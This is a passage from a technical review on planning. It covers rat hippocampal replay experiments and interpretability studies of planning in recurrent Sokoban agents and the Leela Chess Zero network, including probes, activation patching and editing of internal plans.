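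The clearest evidence for such a delayed effect comes from *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (Bhattarai and Dragoi, 2026). Rats spent weeks learning which of six arms went with each of six flavours. The experimenters then replaced three or all six of the flavours. The rats performed at about chance level on the new flavours at first, but performed well after a period of rest and sleep. They learned the new pairs in about one session, compared with 16 for the originals. Disrupting ripples during that rest and sleep prevented the rapid learning. Ripples between sessions can therefore affect choices made much later, but the disruption did not target any particular content, so it can't show which sequences mattered.

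In *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues rewarded rats for producing ripples. They used the eight-arm maze with a moving goal described earlier, and gave a rat food when it produced a large ripple while waiting at a central port. Before the food arrived, the rats produced ripples at roughly twice the rate seen on trials where they only had to wait, but their memory for the goal did not improve significantly.

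This is weak evidence against a role for ripples in choosing. The trained rats had far more ripples before the food arrived than a separate group without the training. But the rats chose an arm only after the whole wait at the port, and over that wait the two groups had similar numbers of ripples.

### Rewarding rats for representing a chosen place

Changing the number of ripples does not control which places they represent. In 2020, Gridchyn and colleagues taught rats where to find food in two environments, then used light to disrupt replay of only one environment while the rats rested. The rats later had more trouble remembering the food locations in that environment than in the other. This shows that the content of replay matters for memory, but the disruption came well before the next choice and affected a whole environment rather than a single path through it.

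Two other teams got rats to produce particular content themselves. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues placed rats on a treadmill surrounded by a virtual arena. The rats first ran to a series of visible goals while the researchers trained a decoder on the rats' place cells. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, and a computer moved each rat through the arena towards whatever position the rat's place cells represented. To reach a goal, the rat had to produce activity for places other than its current location.

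Three rats managed this, and a fourth did not. They took about 15 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 7 when running, though the decoding itself added a few seconds. The same decoded paths would have taken far longer to reach randomly placed goals, so the rats weren't reaching the goals by chance. In a second task, each rat stayed at the centre of the arena and used the same kind of activity to move an object to the goal and hold it there. The rats could do this while standing still, in one case for 44 seconds.

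The goals moved to arbitrary places, so a rat couldn't succeed by repeating one rewarded pattern, and the results are therefore good evidence that rats have some control over which places their hippocampus represents. But the activity lasted for seconds, and removing the brief bursts in which replay usually occurs didn't affect performance. Lai and colleagues say it is still unknown whether rats can control what they replay. The rats could also see the goal and, in most cases, watch the effect of their activity in real time.

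Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, removed that continuous feedback. Six rats explored a Y-shaped maze and then stayed near a port at its centre, where opaque walls hid the ends of the arms. When a rat's cells represented the end of the target arm, a tone sounded and the rat could collect milk at the port. The experimenters switched the target to the other arm every three days.

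The rats represented the target about twice as often as in earlier sessions, when they had earned milk by turning their heads. Activity for the base of the same arm did not increase, so the training hadn't made them represent remote places more often in general. Activity for the end of the other arm increased over the weeks, perhaps because that end had been the target at other times.

Few of these events were forward sequences. Between 65% and 75% represented only the target or jumped to it, and no more than 4% ran along the arm. Only 6% to 11% of remote representations occurred during ripples, and most of the rest occurred while the rats were still. A rat can evidently bring a distant place to mind without tracing a route to it. Interrupting ripples would therefore leave most of these events undisturbed.

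It's less clear whether the rats did this deliberately, as Coulter and colleagues conclude they did. Reward can make an action more frequent without the animal having any goal in mind, and the same may be true of a pattern of brain activity. The results from the virtual arena, where the goals moved, are harder to explain this way.

Neither experiment shows that a rat uses such activity to choose a path. In the virtual arena, activity for a place took the rat there only because the researchers had programmed the computer to respond that way. In the Y-maze, the milk was always at the central port, so the rats did not have to choose an arm. The researchers chose this design to separate remembering a place from acting on the memory.

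### Writing in a path before a choice

None of these experiments triggered the sequence for a particular path in a rat's hippocampus just before the rat chose an arm. To do that, researchers would have to activate the cells for one arm in the right order, within about a tenth of a second, while the rat waited at a junction. They would then test whether the rat took that arm more often. To replace one path with another, they would also have to detect the natural sequence and suppress it before it finished. Activation patching can make this kind of substitution in artificial networks, but doing it in a brain requires precise control over many individual cells.

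Part of the technology needed for the missing experiment exists. *RealtimeDecoder*, the software used in the Y-maze experiment, can decode a position and trigger a response within tens of milliseconds. The randomly induced ripples had little spatial content, which suggests that producing activity with chosen spatial content is harder than decoding it. Coulter and colleagues cite evidence that artificially activating the representation of a remote place can be enough to produce behaviour associated with that place. This comes closest to the missing experiment, but the activity might trigger a learned response to the place without the rat considering a path or comparing it with another.

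The experiment would therefore need several controls. One is to activate the same cells in a scrambled order. If this had the same effect, the rat would be responding to the places and not to the path. Another is to activate the left-path sequence after the rat has learned, without running the path, that the food at its end has lost its value. The rat should still go left if the sequence directly triggers the movement, but should become less likely to go left if the sequence helps it evaluate the option. A rat using a successor representation would also avoid the left arm, so the researchers would have to repeat the test after swapping the exits to distinguish it from a rat that plans.

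## Recurrent agents that plan before they move

Researchers can make an artificial agent imagine a particular path and see whether its next move changes, an experiment that is still missing in rats. This section covers two kinds of recurrent agent. Researchers gave the first a way to imagine moves, and the agent learned during training when to use it. They gave the second no planning mechanism, then looked inside it for one that training might have produced.

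### An agent that can stop to imagine

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar built a recurrent agent that plans before it moves. They first measured how long 94 volunteers spent thinking as they searched small on-screen mazes for a hidden reward. Each time a volunteer reached the reward, the computer moved them to a random square, and they had to find their way back. They had 20 seconds to reach the reward as many times as they could. The volunteers thought longest before the first move of each return and when they were far from the goal.

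The agent that does the same task is a recurrent network with 100 units. Its hidden state h is the list of activations it carries forward. At each step k, the new state depends on the new input x and the previous state:

h_k = φ(x_k, h_{k−1})

The input includes the agent's position, the walls, its last action and any reward. The network uses its hidden state to compute a probability for each of five actions: the four moves and a "rollout", in which the agent stays put and imagines a path.

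At the start of a rollout, the network predicts where the goal is. It then uses its current policy to pick an imagined move, and a small attached network predicts which square that move would lead to. The program computes the input the agent would receive there and runs the recurrent network on it to get the next imagined move. The rollout ends after eight moves, or earlier if the imagined path reaches the predicted goal. The hidden state then returns to what it was before the rollout, and the network receives two extra inputs: the list of imagined moves and a yes-or-no signal for whether they reached the goal.

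These inputs change the hidden state and therefore the probability of each possible next action. The weights stay the same, whereas in Dyna, imagined experience changes stored values.

A move takes 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. Jensen and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on eight million episodes, mainly to collect as many rewards as possible, without programming this rule into it. They also trained it to predict the next square and the goal, which gave it the model of the maze that rollouts need. No training signal passed through the rollouts, so the agent was never directly rewarded for imagining a useful path. But when choosing a rollout led to more reward later, training made that choice more likely in similar situations.

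The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agent, mostly on mazes it had never seen. About 30% of its choices were rollouts, which took up roughly a tenth of its time. Rollouts, like the volunteers' pauses, were more common far from the goal and early in a return. But the agent's probability of a rollout correlated only weakly with a person's thinking time in the same situation. The correlation was 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after accounting for distance from the goal.

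To test whether the rollouts helped, Jensen and colleagues forced the agent to make a set number of them before its first return to the goal. The more rollouts it made, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to get back. When they blocked the results from reaching the network, the additional computation helped much less. The agent also collected fewer rewards when they banned rollouts or moved the same number of rollouts to random moments.

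They then compared pairs of rollouts that started from the same maze, position and hidden state, with only one of each pair reaching the goal. The agent became more likely to take the first imagined move after a successful rollout and less likely to take it after an unsuccessful one. The content of the imagined path therefore changed the agent's choice, so the agent does plan.

Networks of every size also planned less with experience, using fewer rollouts and relying more on immediate responses as training went on. Tolman's rats similarly stopped looking back and forth once they had mastered a problem. A rollout gives the network no new information, so with enough training and capacity, the network could in principle respond equally well without rollouts. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones.

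### How the rollouts compare with rat replay

Jensen and colleagues next looked for the same patterns in Widloski and Foster's recordings from three rats, which captured 187 to 333 cells at a time. The rats moved around a square arena with nine wells and six walls. As in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, they alternated between a "home" well and an "away" well that changed every time. The walls and the home well changed between sessions. A rat knew its goal before a trip home but couldn't know it before a trip to an away well, so the away trips served as a control.

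The analysis included only replays that began at the rat's own position and crossed at least three neighbouring squares of a five-by-five grid. Four statistics agreed with the agent's rollouts:

- The replays passed through walls less often than they would have if the walls had been rotated or reflected (P < 0.001).
- Before trips home, replays passed through the home well more often than through other locations (P < 0.001).
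- When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's first move matched the first replayed move 62% of the time, compared with 40% for unsuccessful replays (P < 0.001). Before away trips, there was no significant difference.
- When a rat made at least three replays in one pause before going home, the later ones reached home more often than the first. The increase was clear for the third replay (P = 0.009) but not for the second (P = 0.068).

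The first two results are weak evidence that the rats were planning. The paths a rat actually took that session also avoided the walls and often led home, so replaying them from memory would produce the same patterns. The third result, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, could arise if a rat replays a route home that it has already chosen.

The researchers included the fourth result to get around this problem. The rat doesn't move between replays in a single pause, so if the replays get better, replaying itself may be improving the rat's policy. But rats might tend to stop replaying after a successful replay. Pauses with three replays would then mostly be ones in which the first replay failed, which would make the later replays look better. In the agent, the researchers removed this bias by drawing a second rollout each time, which they used for scoring but never fed back to the network.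 They couldn't do this in rats, though they think the bias is less likely there because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

Unlike people and the agent, rats did not stay longer at a well when they were further from their goal, possibly because they weren't penalised for waiting. The theory covers only forward replays from the animal's current position. The gain-times-need rule would often favour these replays before a run, but in the eight-arm maze rats mostly replayed places they weren't about to visit.

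The model also predicts that replay should change prefrontal activity, making the replayed actions more likely if the path turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. Nobody had tested this when the paper appeared. Researchers could do so by recording from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex and comparing prefrontal activity just before and just after each replay. Shin and colleagues found that the two regions reactivate together, but this doesn't show whether replay changes prefrontal activity in the predicted way.

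A planning model can reproduce several features of rat replay, and its training explains when planning is worth the time. But the researchers built in the ability to make rollouts, so the model can't show that rats have this ability or that an agent would develop it on its own.

### Sokoban and a network that repeats its computation

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

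Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether a network could learn to plan in such puzzles without a built-in model or search procedure. They used a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its activations form a grid that matches the board, so every square has its own set of numbers, and each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the squares around it. Later studies examined a version with three layers, which runs through all its layers three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. Like other recurrent networks, it also carries its activations over to the next move.

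The training was model-free, which usually teaches an agent cached answers. The agent received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing a level, and a small penalty for each step.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels in the easiest set, compared with 84% for an earlier agent with a built-in way to simulate the future. On levels with more boxes, up to seven in all, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%. Forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start improved its results on harder levels by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting.

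A planner would behave this way, but so might a network with a large set of good rules of thumb that take several ticks to apply. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. It would under their behavioural definition, whatever happened inside it. Researchers had to examine the DRC's activations to find out whether it represented future moves and used them.

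### A plan decoded square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes on a DRC to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe's output was one of the four directions or "never". The researchers took the correct answers from what happened in the rest of the game.

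Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights, so it could do little computation of its own. These probes did much better than probes given the raw board. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network stores information about what will happen on a square at the matching position in its grid of activations.

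Bush and colleagues combined the predictions for all the squares and found that the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. To watch the routes develop, they held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks on an unchanging board. The decoded routes matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went on, averaged over 1,000 games. In individual levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes the network began a route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. Most of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from examples like these, which are weaker evidence than a measurement across many levels.

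An accurate internal plan may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that later layers of a chess network can override a correct solution found by look-ahead. To test whether their agent's plan determined its moves, Bush and colleagues edited the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. Each probe has a vector of weights for each answer, and adding that vector to a square's activations pushes the activations towards that answer. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and added a direction vector to one square to point the agent or box towards the long route. The network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself.

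They tested this on 200 levels for the agent's path and 200 for a box's path, with random vectors of similar size as controls.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to another, but the probes' vectors did much better in almost every case. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to follow the long route, as we would expect if the edit altered the plan and not just the next move.

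They also tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read future moves from a copy, the more that copy gained from extra time to compute. They found some evidence of planning in another game and in a network without recurrence, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Harder levels, and pacing to gain time

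The levels that Bush and colleagues edited were simple ones they had made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on difficult standard levels with a DRC they had trained themselves. Their probe for box movements predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also edited more precisely, by adding just enough of a probe's vector p to raise its score to a chosen level α:

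h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

An edit changes nothing if the score p·h is already above α. On average, 49% of edits to a box's direction had the intended effect. Many failures came from directions that would have trapped the box. When the researchers allowed any alternative direction that avoided an obvious trap, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own path worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous measure.

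The low figure for the agent and the success rates of over 90% on the handmade levels come from different tests, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The handmade levels gave the agent a long walk to a separate region, whereas in ordinary play the boxes it has to push determine much of its path. Success on the handmade levels meant solving the whole level by the long route, while the low figure counted single moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

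Forcing the agent to wait six steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, though the share dropped slightly when the wait exceeded 16 steps. On levels where placing one box too early could block the others, the agent without extra time put its first box on a target about four steps too soon. The decoded plan grew longer and more accurate during the wait, so the extra time presumably let the network find a solution before it made a push it couldn't undo.

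The agent also sometimes walked in a loop back to where it had started, although every step reduced its reward. The decoded plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained an agent that could stand still for a slightly smaller penalty than walking. It stood still for more of its loop steps, but the total number of these steps stayed the same, so the extra time seems to have mattered rather than the walking. Jensen and colleagues had given their agent an action for thinking, whereas this agent learned to use ordinary moves for the same purpose.

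Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network has a plan but doesn't explicitly search for it. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, and the benefit of waiting didn't depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine to solve the level.

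### How the circuit extends, drops and compares paths

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights to explain the computation in more detail, and found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent parts of future paths, and the group calls these path channels. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active on the box's square and the one below it, and a "right" channel is active on the next two squares along the route.

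To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

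Editing the path channels directly also succeeded more often than editing through probes (86% versus 82.5% for boxes, and 53% versus 21% for the agent). According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well and still misidentify some of the activity that produces it.

**Extending a path.** The network first activates squares next to the boxes and targets. It then applies kernels, which are small sets of weights that compute each square's new value from the three-by-three area around it. Some kernels spread activity one square further in the same direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker kernels start a turn, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative activity that stops the spread. The kernels contain part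 of a model of the game because they encode where a push would take a box and which pushes are impossible.

The same kernels can also remove a path that hits a dead end. In one level, a path growing backward from the target reached a wall, turned and hit another. Negative activity from the second wall spread back along the path and weakened it, until a different turn became stronger and led to a solution. When the researchers made the activity at the second wall positive, the network kept the failed path and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated this test across 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had faded next to a square with negative activity. Making that square positive prevented the fading 85% of the time in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but 49% in channels for nearer moves, where negative activity also has other functions.

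When a box can take two routes, the network's channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the stronger one wins. After researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The competition affects only near-future moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done.

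The network can choose a longer path over a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly finished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to reach the target, and it chose the longer one. When they left three squares unfinished on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first, even though it doesn't seem to represent their length.

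This helps explain why the earlier attempt to find a value attached to each plan failed. The network does search in the broad sense, since it develops several lines and compares them. But the comparison depends on how strong the activity is where routes compete, and the researchers found no separate estimate of the reward each complete plan would bring. They now think path activity partly resembles a stored action value, because it spreads information about targets and obstacles along a route and helps select a move.

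The routes are hard to explain as memorised answers. The weights store how single pushes work, and the network uses them to build a route for each board. It was trained on boards ten squares wide, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards the activity faded before a path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the network's state by 1.2 allowed it to solve one level on a board 40 squares wide. That should work if the weights extend paths step by step, but there is no obvious reason it would help a network that had memorised routes. A larger increase could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

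Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. In the main network, the competition between directions appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps. So training on reward alone can reliably produce a plan-like computation, at least in this architecture. The DRC's grid of activations and repeated local updates suit spreading paths across a board, and another kind of network might learn something different.

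The account of the circuit is also incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for reasons unrelated to the best solution.

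## Future moves inside a chess-playing network

The Sokoban agents could build a route over many ticks before each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside a network that chooses each move in a single forward pass. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. In competition, Leela combines the network with a search program that examines many continuations. The researchers removed the search program, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

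### One pass through fifteen layers

Leela's network is a transformer, the design that most language models use. It keeps a list of activations for each of the 64 squares of the board, as a language model does for each token. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads move information between squares. For each board position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to the other. A feed-forward step then processes each square separately.

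After the last layer, the network gives every legal move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called its target square. A slightly smaller version of the network, playing without search on the chess site Lichess, reached a rating above 2600 in fast games. That rating is far above those of most amateurs but below those of the best human players.

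The network learned from the results of search. Leela's developers have the engine play against itself, and before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, uses the network to estimate the chances of winning from there, and passes the estimate back along the line. It repeats this many times. As Sandmann and colleagues describe the procedure, at each position s on the way it follows the move a with the highest value of

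Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result found so far below that move, and P is the probability the network gave it. N(s, a) counts the visits to the move, N(s) counts the visits to all moves from that position, and c sets the weight given to exploring. Most visits go to promising moves. The developers then train the network to reproduce each move's share of the visits in one pass. If 80% of the visits went to a knight move, the network should give it an 80% probability.

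This training makes stored patterns a serious alternative to look-ahead, because the search program has already done the planning and the network only has to produce its answer. A knight move that attacks the king and queen at once is usually good, and a network can learn to recognise that arrangement of pieces without representing what happens next. With enough such patterns, it could match the search very often. But look-ahead would also bring its output closer to the search result, so the training favours whatever works within 15 layers.

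### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and the best continuation for both sides. They counted each player's turn as one move, so Leela makes the first and third moves and its opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the target square of the third move.

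The researchers used a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million, to remove puzzles that a network could solve with simple patterns. They discarded every puzzle in which the small network gave a substantial probability to any of the player's winning moves. Of the rest, they kept only those that Leela solved and in which even the small network readily predicted the opponent's reply, which left about 22,500 puzzles. This filter excludes only patterns that a small network can store, and Leela could store many subtler ones.

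To provide the second input for activation patching, the researchers made a few hundred altered boards for each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They looked for an alteration that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. The original and altered boards then differ in a detail that matters to the solution but not to the patterns the small network uses.

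### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much less likely the winning move became. They expressed the change in log odds:

log odds = ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

where p is the probability of the move. Replacing the activations at the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Lowering this to −1.88 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or 13%. The same change would take a move from 90% to 58%.

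For comparison, the researchers excluded the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, then took the remaining square with the largest effect in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it measures one square, chosen in advance, against the one with the largest effect out of 61.

The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the altered square, which is unavoidable because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers it was the target of the third move. In the late layers it was the target of the first move, where the network computes that move's score. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make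 the winning move worse.

A stored pattern could also make h4 important. If the network had learned that an open file beside a trapped king is a good sign, it might store some of that information at h4 without representing a rook moving there. The researchers therefore examined how the network uses the information at h4.

### From the third move back to the first

Patching the output of one attention head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In about 30% of puzzles, this head's largest attention weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, this weight carries information from h4 to g6, against the order of play, similar to how reverse replay can pass value back along a path.

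Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so such a large effect from one of them is good evidence that this link matters in some positions. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so either information about the third move also reaches the first by other routes, or it matters less.

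Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that in 78 of the 360 heads, the attention weights follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head, for instance, connects h4 with the squares that a rook on h4 could reach. In the heads for the type of piece making the third move, the researchers blocked information from leaving that move's target square. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself.

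They tested this on puzzles with more than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. In 60% of them, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. Patterns in the current position do not easily explain this result, because the piece whose movements matter is not yet on the relevant square. A pattern detector might use the same connections to find squares from which a rook would attack the king, but it would then already be representing a possible future move, so the pattern explanation begins to overlap with the lookahead one.

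Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move. It gives each square y a score for being the target:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

Here h_y is the list of activations at square y, h₁ is the list at the first move's target, U and V are matrices learned by the probe, and c is a constant. The dot multiplies the two transformed lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which is how an attention head compares two squares. Applied after layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. On a copy of Leela with random weights it was right in 15%, and guessing would be right in under 2%.

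Such high accuracy is possible only because the researchers selected positions with forced lines that Leela solves, so it provides little evidence about ordinary positions. They also stress that they followed a single line of play, did not test whether the network compares alternatives, and can't give the full algorithm. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

The selection also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, usually accepting a sacrifice, from 47% to 83%. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles, where cutting the link in L12H12 from the third move to the first had less effect than removing all the head's other weights. The best-documented part of the mechanism may therefore apply mainly to sacrifices.

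### Further ahead, and along a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles and sorted them by which moves land on the same square. Changing the activations at the fifth move's target affected the winning first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere. It almost disappeared when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

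The evidence is much weaker for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. In about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the move's target square usually had a small effect, and a probe predicted it only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

L12H12 also connects the fifth move's target to the first move's. It responds to the same arrangement of captures whether it occurs in moves one to three or in moves three to five. This reuse looks more like a general procedure than a separate stored answer for each tactic. The pattern has exceptions, and L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate. In other lines, another head, L12H17, matters more. Probes can also read the opponent's replies, but patching them has little direct effect, so the network may represent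 these replies without using them much.

To look for signs of search, Cruz needed positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The network also had to assign a high probability to how each line would continue, and the moves had to land on different squares so that Cruz could separate their effects. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

When Cruz patched the third move's target square in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. The choice therefore depends on future moves in both lines. But the effects were small, and the four types of puzzle shown contained only 36 to 111 examples each. Attention head L12H12 linked later moves to earlier ones within each line but showed little sign of linking the two lines. The network might compare them only when it converts move scores into probabilities. Since the probabilities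 must add up to 1, lowering one move's score makes its rival more likely. The network searches in the sense that it compares several lines, but nobody has found connections in it through which the lines compete, like those Taufeeque and colleagues found in the Sokoban network.

Cruz also composed some puzzles by hand in which two first moves each forced checkmate on the player's next turn. Leela sometimes played neither, even in fairly simple positions. Its training may have lacked such positions, since none appeared in the Lichess puzzles. A dependable look-ahead procedure should still work in an unfamiliar position, so this failure is some evidence that Leela relies on stored patterns.

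Cruz says the experiments can't establish whether the network is truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. One suggestion is to test it on chess with slightly different rules, which would resemble swapping the exits in the small maze. But Leela's input describes only the current state of the game, and the rules are built into its weights, so it couldn't account for the new rules without further training.

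### Correct moves that disappear before the output

A missed checkmate doesn't necessarily mean that look-ahead failed. Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found that Leela's middle layers often favour the right move but the final output favours another. To see what the network would play after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the usual output stage.

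The moves obtained this way were sensible and improved with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) In most positions, the ranking of moves kept changing and became final only in the last few layers.

A "forgotten" puzzle is one in which the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela found the rest of the solution once the earlier moves had been played.

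In one of these puzzles, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1. White has to take it, and then a black rook gives checkmate on a1. The main alternative is a quiet pawn advance, which loses.

| Move probabilities read after | Queen sacrifice | Pawn advance |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 28% | 27% |
| Layer 10 | 33% | 25% |
| Layer 12 | 42% | 34% |
| Layer 13 | 57% | 9% |
| Final output | 36.0% | 36.1% |

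Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of winning. When the researchers played the sacrifice on the board and ran the network again, this output gave Black a 99.3% chance, compared with 0.2% after the pawn advance. It rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, so its estimate was rarely wrong about the result of the move.

Most of the puzzles resemble this one. About 87% involve a sacrifice and 77% begin with a check. In 68%, Leela played a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate, many of them on the player's next turn.

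### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The middle layers could have found these moves by chance or by a simple attacking pattern, in which case the network would not have lost any look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The correct move still had some probability in the output, so they could measure whether disrupting a future move lowered that probability.

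The results followed the same pattern as in solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The target squares of future moves mattered most in the middle layers, while the first move's target square mattered most in the late layers. A probe predicted the third move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the link in attention head L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

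These results are for the whole set of puzzles and don't guarantee that every puzzle involves look-ahead. The researchers also checked puzzles one at a time, counting look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. They found it in 86% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.

They then tested how often the correct move depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 of the puzzles with look-ahead present, the correct move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link removed it from the top in 30% of these, compared with 6% when they cut the head's strongest other link. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control. In the remaining puzzles, the network may use other routes or may not need look-ahead. So look-ahead often helped put the correct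 move on top, but the evidence doesn't show that it did so in every forgotten puzzle.

### A preference for safe play

In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first after the last layer's attention heads. Only the feed-forward step remained, so that step displaced the correct move in these puzzles. Because the network tended to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safety.

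They measured it using concepts such as king safety and threats, which an older chess program, Stockfish 8, calculates by hand-written formulas. For a concept c, the preference of a layer is

Σ π(m) · [ c(after m) − c(now) ]

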